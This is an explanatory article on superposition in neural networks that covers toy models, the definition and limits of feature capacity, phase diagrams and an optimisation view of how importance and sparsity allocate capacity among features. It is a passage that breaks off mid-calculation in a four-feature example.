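# Competition among features for capacity in neural networks

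## Features, superposition and the toy model

A neural network represents an input as fixed-length lists of numbers. The data usually has far more properties worth representing than a list has entries. After training, some properties have the capacity of a full entry to themselves, some share capacity with others, and some are not represented at all. Interpretability researchers often describe this as features competing for capacity. Much of what they know comes from very small networks trained on artificial data whose features they designed.

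A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into m new numbers, which specify a point in m-dimensional space, just as three coordinates specify a point in a room. These conversions depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, with zero for a perfect match. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this thousands of times. In its plain form, it changes the weights only to lower the loss.

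A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent as a direction in a layer, such as the presence of a curve in an image patch or the fact that a text is in French. Each feature i has an embedding vector W_i, which gives its direction and length in the layer. If several features are present with strengths x_1, x_2 and so on, the layer's activation vector is the sum x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …. The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

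This account of features is incomplete. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the work from the AI company Anthropic on which most later studies build, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer three working definitions of a feature without fully committing to any of them. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to language models that represent days and months in a circle, which no single direction captures. The toy model avoids these problems because each feature is one coordinate of the input.

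### More directions than dimensions

An m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If the angles between directions can differ from 90 degrees by a small fixed amount, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping embedding vectors.

When the embedding vectors of two features overlap, each feature causes an error in the other, called interference. Reading a feature back from the layer means measuring how far the layer's point lies along that feature's direction, and any overlapping feature also moves the point along it. For this reason, Shi and colleagues speak of superposition only when features overlap and a single decoder, a procedure for reading values back out of the layer, recovers every feature to a stated accuracy.

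Superposition is distinct from polysemanticity, though people often confuse the two. A neuron (a single entry in a layer's list of activations) is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties, as many do. Superposition can make neurons polysemantic, but so can a rotation. Suppose two features lie at right angles, one along each neuron's axis, and both are rotated 45 degrees in the same direction. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features remain at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement.

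### How the toy model works

Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to show superposition in a case where anyone can inspect the vectors directly. The network receives n features, squeezes them into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct all n:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of n feature values and W is a table of weights with one column per feature; column i is the embedding vector W_i. Multiplying x by W gives the point in the m-dimensional layer. Multiplying that point by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far the point lies along each embedding vector. The bias b adds a constant to each of these n results. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero.

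The inputs are synthetic. Each feature is present with probability p, called its activation probability. When present, it takes a random value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. A sparse feature has a low p. In most of the experiments, the features are independent and have the same p. Sparse features make the inputs more realistic, since most patches of a photograph contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

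Features also differ in how much they matter, and the loss carries this difference as a weight on each feature's squared error:

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², summed over the inputs

I_i is the importance of feature i. The experimenter sets the importances and activation probabilities before training, and gradient descent adjusts only W and b.

The ReLU can let a layer represent more features than it has dimensions. Suppose the layer has one dimension and two features, with embedding vectors +1 and −1. Elhage and colleagues call this an antipodal pair. If only the first feature is present, with value 0.8, the layer holds 0.8 and the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU sets the second to zero, so both features are recovered exactly. If both are present, at 0.8 and 0.5, the layer holds 0.3, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong.

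How often the second case occurs depends on p. Shi and colleagues consider a version where each feature is either 0 or 1. The pair then fails only when both features are present, which has probability p², so the expected squared error over the two is 2p². Giving the dimension to one feature and always outputting zero for the other has an expected error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. They note that this baseline is a little unfair, since a network can do better by outputting the dropped feature's average value. That reduces the error to p(1 − p), and sharing is then better only when p is below one third. A linear decoder does much worse with the same shared dimension, leaving half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are.

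### The first experiments

In its opening experiment, *Toy Models of Superposition* trains a network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions, at several levels of sparsity. When every feature is always present, the network represents the two most important in perpendicular directions and leaves out the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time (p = 0.2), the four most important form two antipodal pairs, and the fifth is still left out. At 90% (p = 0.1), the network represents all five, arranged in a regular or nearly regular pentagon.

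The pentagon produces positive interference, which the pairs avoid. Neighbouring vectors in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so with vectors of length 1, each active feature adds about 0.31 of its value to the reading of each of its two neighbours. The ReLU lets these contributions through because they are positive. A slightly negative bias reduces them, but it also reduces the true signal by the same amount.

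A second experiment uses 20 features in 5 dimensions, with importance I_i = 0.7^i, so the first feature is nearly 900 times as important as the last. Elhage and colleagues compare the ReLU network with the same network without the ReLU, which is linear. They check which features each network represents by measuring the length of each feature's embedding vector, which is about 1 for a fully represented feature and about 0 for an absent one. To see which features share dimensions with others, they project all the other vectors onto each feature's direction and sum the squares of the projections.

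Whatever the sparsity, the linear network keeps the five most important features, at right angles to one another. For each of the other fifteen, it outputs the feature's average value, which the bias supplies. This is an instance of the classical result, restated in *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), that a linear network with m dimensions keeps at most m features.

On dense data the ReLU network reaches the same solution. As the features become sparser, it represents more of them, and the less important ones begin to overlap while the most important keep dimensions of their own. At high sparsity every represented feature overlaps with others. The same pattern appears with 80 features in 20 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues include notes from researchers at Redwood Research (an AI safety group), DeepMind and OpenAI who independently reproduced the basic experiments.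 The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between the outcomes change considerably when other functions replace the ReLU.

### Feature benefit and interference

Why the linear network never shares, and the ReLU network does, comes out of the loss itself. Take the linear network without its bias, and write n_i for the squared length of W_i. The reading for feature j is n_j x_j, plus a contribution (W_j · W_i) x_i from every other feature i. The dot product W_j · W_i measures the overlap of the two vectors and is zero when they are perpendicular. If the inputs are independent and average to zero, the cross terms cancel in the mean squared error, and up to a constant factor two sums remain:

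L ≈ Σ_i I_i (1 − n_i)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

Elhage and colleagues adapt this from earlier work on how linear networks learn, and call the first sum feature benefit and the second interference. The first shrinks as a feature's vector grows towards length 1. The second grows whenever two vectors overlap. When feature i disturbs the reading of feature j, the loss weights the damage by the importance of j. A vector that points in nearly the same direction as a very important feature's vector therefore adds a lot to the loss, even if its own feature matters little.

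In the linear case, two equally important features gain nothing by sharing one dimension. Suppose each has importance 1. Giving the whole dimension to one feature produces a loss of 1, because the other is not represented. Representing both at full length in opposite directions removes that loss but adds 2 in interference. Shorter vectors do no better than leaving one feature out. If their squared lengths add up to 1, the total loss is still 1, however that sum is divided between the features. Elhage and colleagues state the general result that a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

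The ReLU changes the second sum. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are present in an input. When p is small, almost all inputs contain no feature or just one. The inputs with no feature only penalise positive biases. For inputs in which a single feature is present at full strength, the loss becomes

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(n_i + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

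The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a negative overlap between two features adds no error when only one of them is present. The antipodal pair's interference penalty, which was 2 in the linear network, is therefore 0 here. The pair still produces error when both features are present, but as p falls, such inputs become rare much faster than inputs with only one of the two. With a negative bias, the ReLU also removes the interference from small positive overlaps.

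### What can happen to a feature

According to Elhage and colleagues, training can leave a feature in one of three conditions. The feature may have its own dimension, with an embedding vector of length about 1 that is perpendicular to all the other features' vectors. It may share a dimension with other features, in which case its capacity, the fraction of a dimension it holds, is between 0 and 1; each feature in an antipodal pair, for example, has a capacity of one half. Or it may be dropped: its embedding vector shrinks to zero or nearly zero, and the network outputs the same constant for it on every input.

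The list covers most cases but not all. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias, in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. He found that when both features are important and often present, their vectors can end up pointing the same way, each with length about 0.71. Each output is then the average of the two features, so the network cannot tell them apart.

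When features are very sparse, a feature can have little capacity and still be represented. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of methods for finding features, put 160 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature absent 99% of the time. Every feature's capacity came out near 0.08, low enough that the audit's own cut-off would have classed all 160 as dropped. But their vectors were longer than those of features with a whole dimension each, and the reconstruction error was low.

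As a control, the same audit gave the model as many dimensions as features. Every feature then got its own dimension at all seven levels of sparsity, so in this model features share dimensions or get dropped because there are too few dimensions. A shortage of dimensions can also cause a model to represent some features and largely drop others when all are equally important and equally likely to appear. Guo and colleagues trained toy models on 10,000 such features, with about 50 present at a time. In narrow layers, some features ended up with vectors of ordinary length and the rest with vectors of almost zero length.

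Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results carry over to large networks. The features of a trained language model are not known in advance, so researchers must first estimate them.

Researchers described features as rivals from the start. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, refer in a later note to "pressure" that rises with the number of features competing to be represented. This competition could be understood in at least three ways. If features resemble species in a common habitat, each has its own growth rate, which rivals lower. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) describes rival representations inside a network in much these terms. If features resemble genes, what counts is how many copies each variant leaves, and that number can rise even while the organism carrying the gene does worse. Or the loss alone may determine each feature's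 share of capacity, according to how that share affects the total loss, as in the constrained optimisation that Scherlis and colleagues set out in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). In that case, features have no interests of their own to pursue.

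## Capacity: the limited resource

A feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension that it holds, has an exact definition that uses only the embedding vectors:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The numerator is the squared overlap of W_i with itself. The denominator is the sum of its squared overlaps with every feature's vector, including its own. If W_i is perpendicular to all the others, the numerator and denominator are equal and the capacity is 1. Any overlap with another vector increases the denominator, which lowers the capacity. For a dropped feature the formula gives 0/0, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* sets the capacity to 0.

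If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, C_i is also the fraction of the variance in feature i's reading, before the bias and the ReLU, that comes from feature i itself rather than from interference by other features.

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so capacity is easy to calculate for common arrangements. In a pentagon, each vector is 72 degrees from two of the others and 144 degrees from the remaining two. The squared cosines are about 0.095 and 0.655, so the denominator is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, and the capacity is 1/2.5, or 2/5.

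| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Denominator | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2/5 |

Trained toy models do produce these values. Elhage and colleagues gave a model 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions and varied the sparsity. The capacities clustered at the fractions in the table and at 3/8, which corresponds to eight features sharing three dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the model mostly arranged features in antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model.

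### Length, neurons and bits

A feature's capacity is different from the length of its vector. Doubling the length of every vector in a layer leaves all the capacities unchanged, and a feature with a dimension to itself has capacity 1 whatever the length of its vector. When features share a dimension, their capacities depend on the relative lengths of their vectors. For example, if two features lie along one dimension with vectors of length 1 and 2, their capacities are 1/5 and 4/5.

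The number of neurons, m, sets the total capacity available, but a feature's capacity is not the number of neurons that respond to it. Rotating all the feature vectors together changes which neurons respond to a feature without changing its capacity.

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call capacity. One is the number of distinguishable messages, which can be expressed in bits and depends on precision. If each of a layer's 20 entries lies between −1 and 1 and a reader can distinguish steps of 0.01, the layer has at most 201²⁰ distinguishable states, or about 153 bits. Steps ten times finer raise this to about 219 bits without changing the number of dimensions or the features' capacities.

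Accuracy is separate too: as the features in an antipodal pair become rarer, their error falls, but both capacities stay at 1/2.

### Why the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions

In the table, the capacities in each arrangement add up to the number of dimensions it occupies. For example, three features with capacity 2/3 each add up to 2, as do five with capacity 2/5. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities in a layer add up to at most m, the layer's number of dimensions, and the argument has a simple geometric form.

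The overlaps of feature i with all n features, W_i · W_1 through W_i · W_n, form a vector in an n-dimensional space with one axis per feature. C_i is the squared cosine of the angle between this vector and feature i's own axis. It is 1 if the vector lies along that axis, and it falls as the vector tilts towards the axes of other features.

Each embedding vector has only m entries, so all n arrows lie in a flat m-dimensional slice of the larger space. The direction in the slice closest to feature i's axis is the axis's perpendicular projection onto the slice. If the axis has length 1, an arrow in that direction has a squared cosine with the axis equal to the projection's squared length, which is the most capacity feature i can have in this slice.

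The squared lengths of the n shadows always add up to m. Some set of m perpendicular directions of length 1 spans the slice, and the squared length of an axis's shadow is the sum of its squared components along these directions. Over all n axes, each direction contributes the squares of its n coordinates, which add up to 1. The total over the m directions is therefore m, so the capacities cannot add up to more than m.

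With three features and two dimensions, the slice is a plane in three-dimensional space. If the plane contains the first two axes, the squared shadows are 1, 1 and 0, so two features have their own dimensions and the third is missing. A plane equally inclined to all three axes gives 2/3 for each, which is the triangle. A plane that contains the first axis and is equally inclined to the other two gives 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the first feature has its own dimension and the other two form an antipodal pair. Tilting the plane towards one axis lengthens that axis's shadow and must shorten at least one other.

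Scherlis and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any list of n numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to m, there are embedding vectors with exactly those capacities. Geometry therefore fixes the total capacity, while the loss determines how it is divided among the features.

A feature can gain capacity without another losing any, unless the total has already reached m. For example, two features in two dimensions, with vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, have a capacity of 0.8 each. Their total is 1.6, and both can rise to 1 if the angle widens to 90 degrees.

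Whether the missing 0.4 is wasted depends on the decoder. The toy model reads features back with Wᵀ, so the two vectors interfere with each other. A decoder with its own reading directions could separate them completely. Scherlis and colleagues offer an alternative definition, in which capacity is the squared shadow itself. This gives both features capacity 1 and makes the total equal m for almost any W. They suspect that this definition corresponds to the best linear decoder, though they had not checked the mathematics, and they leave open which definition is more useful for realistic networks.

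### Saturated layers

A layer is saturated when its features' capacities add up to m. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training saturates the layer in toy models. They trained 3,200 models with 1,024 equally important features, using 32 layer widths from 16 to 512 dimensions, 50 levels of sparsity from 0 to 99%, and two runs for each combination. The total capacity stayed close to m throughout, falling slightly short when the features were very sparse.

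The wide layers provide better evidence than the narrow ones that training uses up the available capacity, because even random vectors would use nearly all the capacity of a narrow layer. Random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so 1,024 of them would have capacities totalling about 15.8 in 16 dimensions, but only about 342 in 512 dimensions.

Saturation is common in toy models, but very sparse features can, by this measure, leave a good deal of capacity unused. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the capacities of 160 very sparse features total only about 13 in a 20-dimensional layer.

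Saturation limits which features can interfere with each other. At the bound, each feature's vector of overlaps equals the projection of its axis onto the space spanned by all the overlap vectors, multiplied by a scale factor λ that can vary between features. Feature i's overlap with feature j equals j's overlap with i, and the projections have the same symmetry, so two features with different values of λ must have zero overlap. The features therefore fall into groups, one for each value of λ, which occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces. A feature can suffer interference only from members of its own group.

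Within a group, capacity is proportional to squared length: C_i = n_i/λ. The vectors are also spread evenly, in the sense that their squared projections onto any direction in the group's subspace add up to λ.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining dimension. For vectors of length 1, λ is 3/2 in the triangle and 2 in the pair, which gives each feature a capacity of 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair. The five capacities add up to 3, the number of dimensions, so the layer is saturated. The values of "heads" and "tails" don't affect the readings of the other three features.

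The theorem requires exact saturation, which trained models only approximate. Ivanov and colleagues checked how well the grouping holds across the 3.3 million features in their runs. Denser features fit the grouping closely, but at high sparsity a few features spread across several groups.

### Blocks of different sizes

Scherlis and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that every saturated layer divides in this way, though their division is slightly finer. Two antipodal pairs on perpendicular dimensions have the same λ if all their vectors are equally long, so the theorem of Ivanov and colleagues puts the four features in one group, even though the pairs do not interfere with each other. Scherlis and colleagues divide the features into the smallest possible blocks, so each pair is its own block.

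Block size affects how features can share capacity. The capacities in a block must add up to the number of dimensions it spans. In a block of two features, which spans one dimension, one feature gains whatever the other loses. A block of fifty features in twenty dimensions allows almost any division. But the lengths in a block are tied to the capacities through n_i = λC_i, so a network with one large block can only rescale all its vectors together, while a network with many small blocks can rescale each block independently.

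When features are equally important, the ReLU toy model tends to arrange them in small blocks. For five features in three dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured capacities of 2/3 and 1/2, the values for a triangle of three features in two dimensions and a separate pair in the third. If all five had spread over a single shape with six triangular faces, each would have had a capacity of about 3/5.

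Scherlis and colleagues found the opposite in their quadratic model, which squares its activations and adds them up to produce a single output. All the features that share dimensions in that model belong to one large block. Its loss is lowest when lengths are proportional to capacities anyway, so the large block does not raise the loss. The ReLU model seems to benefit from setting lengths separately. How many others a feature competes with therefore depends on the architecture as well as on the number of features and dimensions.

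A feature can also leave its block. As its vector grows relative to the others, the feature gains capacity and its vector becomes closer to perpendicular to them. At capacity 1, the feature forms its own block, and changes in its vector's length no longer affect any feature's capacity. If the vector shrinks to zero, the feature is no longer represented, and the other features in the block divide its capacity.

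### Are real networks short of capacity?

The toy models in these experiments all have too few dimensions by design. Researchers don't know a real network's features in advance, so they cannot add up the features' capacities and compare the total with m.

Neurons can be polysemantic even in a network with at least as many dimensions as features, so polysemantic neurons alone do not show that capacity is scarce. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on such networks, in which random starting weights can associate several features with the same neuron and a penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there.

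Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer carries. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the layer's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction stands for one estimated feature. Its share p_i is its total activation over many inputs, divided by the total activation of all the features. The effective number of features is then

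F = e^H, where H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the activation is spread. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

To check the method, Bereska and colleagues applied it to 100 toy models with 20 features in 5 dimensions, where they could also compute reference values from the known weights. The method's values had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

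They then applied it to Pythia-70M, a small language model. In one of its early layers, about 21,000 dictionary features were active at least sometimes. The paper gives two different effective numbers of features for this layer. The main text gives 5,600, which would be about 11 per neuron, and a caption gives 10,000, which the paper equates with 20 per neuron.

Other networks had more dimensions than they needed. Bereska and colleagues studied small transformers, the architecture behind language models, that reverse or sort short sequences. The reversal network used about 12 effective features in 45 dimensions. When they reduced it below 12 dimensions, the number of effective features fell in step with the number of dimensions, and accuracy eventually collapsed. The network was then short of capacity but did not use superposition, probably because its features are active on most inputs.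 A capacity shortage and superposition can therefore occur separately.

The most direct evidence that capacity constrains a network comes from changing its width. Bereska and colleagues varied the width of networks in adversarial training, where a network learns from inputs slightly altered to mislead it. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, which implies that adversarial training should reduce superposition.

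The effect depended on the number of classes and the width of the network. In image classifiers with two classes, the effective number of features rose to as much as twice its original value, but with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. On a dataset of handwritten digits, networks with 8 hidden neurons lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image network, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the late layers grew up to fourfold. At a quarter of the normal width, the late layers no longer gained features.

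Bereska and colleagues call these outcomes the abundance regime, in which a network with spare capacity adds features, and the scarcity regime, in which a network that is narrow or has a hard task loses them. Widening a network reverses its response to the same adversarial training, which would be hard to explain if dimensions were never in short supply. But the account doesn't explain why, in some cases, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below the starting point.

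The counts vary with the size of the dictionary and the settings of the sparse autoencoder, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks measured in the same way and not reading F as a literal number of features. F also depends only on how active the features are, not on the angles between them, so it cannot show whether a layer is saturated.

Further evidence comes from how the loss changes as a model gets wider, which Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) study in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. As Shi and colleagues summarise the argument, a toy model in strong superposition has embedding vectors that point in roughly random directions, so their mean squared overlap is 1/m, where m is the model's width. If interference causes most of the loss, the loss should also fall as 1/m. When activation probabilities fall steeply from one feature to the next, the exponent of this decline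 depends on how steeply they fall.

Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with openly available language models. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and studied the vectors that each model's final layer, the language-model head, assigns to the tokens. The part of the loss that depends on width was inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of that part, compared with 50% if the exponent were exactly 1.

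Shi and colleagues accept this as support for a particular view of the head, but not as proof that interference governs the loss throughout the network, since other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. As a stronger test, they propose changing the width or the feature statistics and checking whether the measured interference predicts how the loss responds.

C_i describes the geometry of the embedding vectors, so a feature can have a large share of a dimension even if the later layers make no use of it. Ivanov and colleagues verified saturation, the point where one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it, only in toy models. No one has measured whether the features of a language model have reached that point.

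## How importance and sparsity set each feature's share

The smallest case of features competing for capacity has two features and one dimension. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance r, where r is at most 1. As in the toy model, each feature is present with probability p and, when present, takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network can represent both as an antipodal pair, or it can give the dimension to the first feature and drop the second.

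### Sharing or dropping

An antipodal pair with vectors of length 1 and no bias makes errors only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Both outputs are then too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages 1/6, so the expected loss from sharing is

(1 + r)p²/6

If the network drops the second feature, it reconstructs the first exactly. Its best constant output for the second is that feature's average value, p/2, which leaves an error equal to the feature's variance. The expected loss is then

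r(p/3 − p²/4)

Sharing has the lower loss when

p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

When the two features are equally important (r = 1), the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57. It falls to 0.44 at r = 0.5 and 0.16 at r = 0.1, and is close to 2r when r is very small. It falls because a less important feature interferes with reading its partner just as much as an important one would, while the benefit of representing it shrinks in proportion to r.

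For equally important features that are either 0 or 1, the threshold was one third. Two such features cancel completely when both are present, but when feature values vary, part of the larger one remains.

Rarity has a different effect from low importance. Suppose two features both have importance 1 but have different activation probabilities, p_1 and p_2. Sharing a dimension gives an expected loss of p_1p_2/3, and dropping the second feature gives p_2/3 − p_2²/4, so sharing is better when p_1 is below 1 − 3p_2/4. This condition is easier to meet when the second feature is rarer, because a rare feature seldom interferes with its partner. For example, a feature present 1% of the time can share a dimension with one present 50% of the time. But if both are present 50% of the time and the second has an importance of 0.02, dropping the second gives a lower loss. The second feature's importance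 multiplied by its activation probability is 0.01 in both cases, so that product alone does not determine whether a feature shares a dimension or is dropped.

These formulas fix the length of the vectors at 1. Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, let the lengths vary and calculated the exact loss for two equally important features without a bias. The antipodal pair becomes the best solution when p falls below about 0.58, close to the threshold of 4/7 for fixed lengths. Without a bias, the alternative is the arrangement Tom McGrath found, in which both vectors point the same way. Its loss is also p/3 − p²/4, so the small difference between the thresholds comes entirely from the length of the antipodal vectors. At Gerraty's threshold, their best length is about 1.06, which slightly reduces the error when both features are present.

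### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues trained this two-feature network across a grid of settings, keeping the first feature's importance at 1 while varying the second's from 0.1 to 10 and the activation probability of both from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They call the resulting map a phase diagram, after the charts in physics that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. In its three regions, the second feature is dropped, shares the dimension with the first, or has the dimension to itself.

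The threshold formula reproduces this layout. When the second feature is more important, the two features swap roles, so 1/r replaces r. The features share the dimension inside a wedge with its tip at equal importance and p = 0.57. Its edges fall to p = 0.16 at importances of 0.1 and 10. Above the wedge, the more important feature occupies the whole dimension.

The best arrangement changes abruptly at each edge of the wedge. The solutions on either side have equal losses at the edge, but their losses change at different rates as p changes. With equal importance, the slope of the lowest achievable loss drops from 0.38 just below the threshold to 0.05 just above it. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, the physics term for a transition where the slope jumps.

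In trained networks, the boundaries between the three regions blur near the tip of the wedge, where the regions meet. The calculated diagram compares only three fixed solutions, but McGrath's exact solution has minima between them, and in part of the diagram these minima move smoothly as p changes. McGrath attributes the blur to this. Shi and colleagues also point out that the trained diagram shows the solutions that training reached, which may not be the best ones.

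With three features in two dimensions, a feature's rank matters more. Elhage and colleagues compare four solutions: the network drops the extra feature, drops one of the other two, pairs the extra feature with one of them, or pairs those two with each other. If the other two have importance 1, the same formulas imply that an extra feature with importance r below 1 shares a dimension when p is below 4r/(2 + 5r) and is otherwise dropped. An extra feature with importance above 1 always has its own dimension, and the other two share the remaining one when p is below 0.57. The comparison leaves out arrangements like the triangle, where all three features overlap.

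### A common price for capacity

Comparing solutions one by one becomes impractical with many features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* gives a general rule instead, which starts by writing the loss as a function of the capacities. For any list of capacities, the embedding vectors can still differ in other ways, such as their lengths. Let L(C_1, …, C_n) be the lowest loss that any of these choices achieves. The best allocation then solves

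minimise L(C_1, …, C_n), subject to 0 ≤ C_i ≤ 1 for every feature and C_1 + … + C_n ≤ m

The best allocation of capacity depends on each feature's marginal loss reduction, −∂L/∂C_i, which is how fast the loss falls as the feature gains capacity. Suppose features A and B each have some capacity but less than a whole dimension. If A's marginal loss reduction is 5 and B's is 2, moving 0.01 of a dimension from B to A lowers the loss by about 0.03. An allocation that can be improved this way isn't optimal, so at the minimum all features that share dimensions have the same marginal loss reduction.

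This common value is λ, the Lagrange multiplier of the limit on total capacity. It acts as a price:

- A feature with a capacity between 0 and 1 has a marginal loss reduction equal to λ.
- A feature with a whole dimension has a marginal loss reduction of at least λ, but it cannot receive more capacity.
- A dropped feature has a marginal loss reduction of at most λ, even for its first sliver of capacity.

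λ is also the rate at which the loss would fall if the total capacity increased slightly. No feature pays this price or sets it; it comes out of minimising a single loss for the whole layer.

The rule assumes that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss, so the best allocation uses all m dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues measured total capacities close to m in their toy models, which is consistent with this. The rule also assumes that embedding vectors exist for every list of capacities within the limits, which Scherlis and colleagues prove for their definition of capacity.

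The first assumption is less secure for very sparse features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, such features left about a third of the layer's capacity unused. If that allocation were a true minimum, the limit on total capacity would not bind, and the marginal value of capacity would be zero. The rule would then not explain why some features have more capacity than others.

Any other measure of capacity that meets the two assumptions leads to the same rule. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) sets up a similar allocation problem, in which features compete for a limited supply of neurons that represent them cleanly. The features' importance follows a power law, so a few matter a great deal and a long tail matters little. The best allocation isolates the most important features well and the tail partly.

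### Diminishing and increasing returns

Equal marginal loss reductions don't guarantee the best allocation, which also depends on how a feature's marginal loss reduction changes as the feature gains capacity.

When returns diminish, each additional unit of capacity lowers the loss by less than the last. Suppose features A and B share one dimension, and a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for either. Moving some capacity from B to A makes further capacity less useful to A and more useful to B, so moving it back would lower the loss. The shared allocation is therefore stable.

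With increasing returns, moving capacity from B to A raises A's marginal loss reduction and lowers B's. Moving more capacity to A then lowers the loss further, until A has the whole dimension and B has none. The loss is therefore highest where the two marginal loss reductions are equal, and the best solution has no superposition.

In the models that Scherlis and colleagues studied, returns diminish when features are sparse and increase when they are dense.

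### A model with an exact solution

The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues makes it possible to calculate every feature's share. The network must compute a single number from n features,

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

where v_i, the importance of feature i, is its coefficient in the target. The network multiplies x by W, squares each of the m results, and adds up the squares and a bias. With fewer neurons than features, it cannot in general match the target exactly.

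Multiplying out the squares shows where the errors come from. The network's output contains x_i² with coefficient n_i, the squared length of W_i, which should equal v_i. It also contains products of different features, x_i x_j, with coefficient 2(W_i · W_j), although the target has no such products. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the best bias, the expected loss is

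L = (k − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum is the error from vectors of the wrong length, and the second is interference. The factor k is the features' kurtosis, the average of x_i⁴ when the variance is 1. It is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. For example, a feature that is present with probability p, and equals ±1/√p with either sign equally likely when present, has variance 1 and kurtosis 1/p. As features become sparser, k rises and interference matters less relative to length error.

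From the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps between feature i and all the others add up to n_i²(1/C_i − 1). Substituting this into the loss gives

L = Σ_i [(k − 1)(n_i − v_i)² + 2n_i²(1/C_i − 1)]

Each bracket contains the length and capacity of only one feature. Other features therefore affect feature i's share only through the limit on total capacity. The marginal loss reduction is 2(n_i/C_i)², and with the best length for each capacity it becomes

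2[(k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)]²

If the kurtosis k is above 3, the denominator grows with C_i, so each additional unit of capacity reduces the loss by less. If k is below 3, the denominator shrinks as C_i grows, so each additional unit reduces the loss by more. If k is exactly 3, as in a normal distribution, the marginal loss reduction stays constant at 2v_i².

At the minimum, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal loss reduction, and so the same ratio n_i/C_i. In their formulas for this model, Scherlis and colleagues use λ for this ratio, so the price itself is 2λ². The ratio is also the scale factor that links squared length to capacity in a saturated block. When k is above 3, the best capacities are

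C_i = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. The value of λ is the one that makes the capacities add up to m. A feature has its own dimension if v_i is above λ, and the network drops it if (k − 1)v_i/2 is below λ.

### Four features in two dimensions

Suppose there are two dimensions and four features, with importances 3, 1, 0.8 and 0.1. At k = 9, which corresponds to p = 1/9 for the features just described, the first feature has a dimension to itself. The second and third share the other dimension, so their capacities add up to 1:

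(8/6)(1 + 0.8)/λ − 2(2/6) = 1

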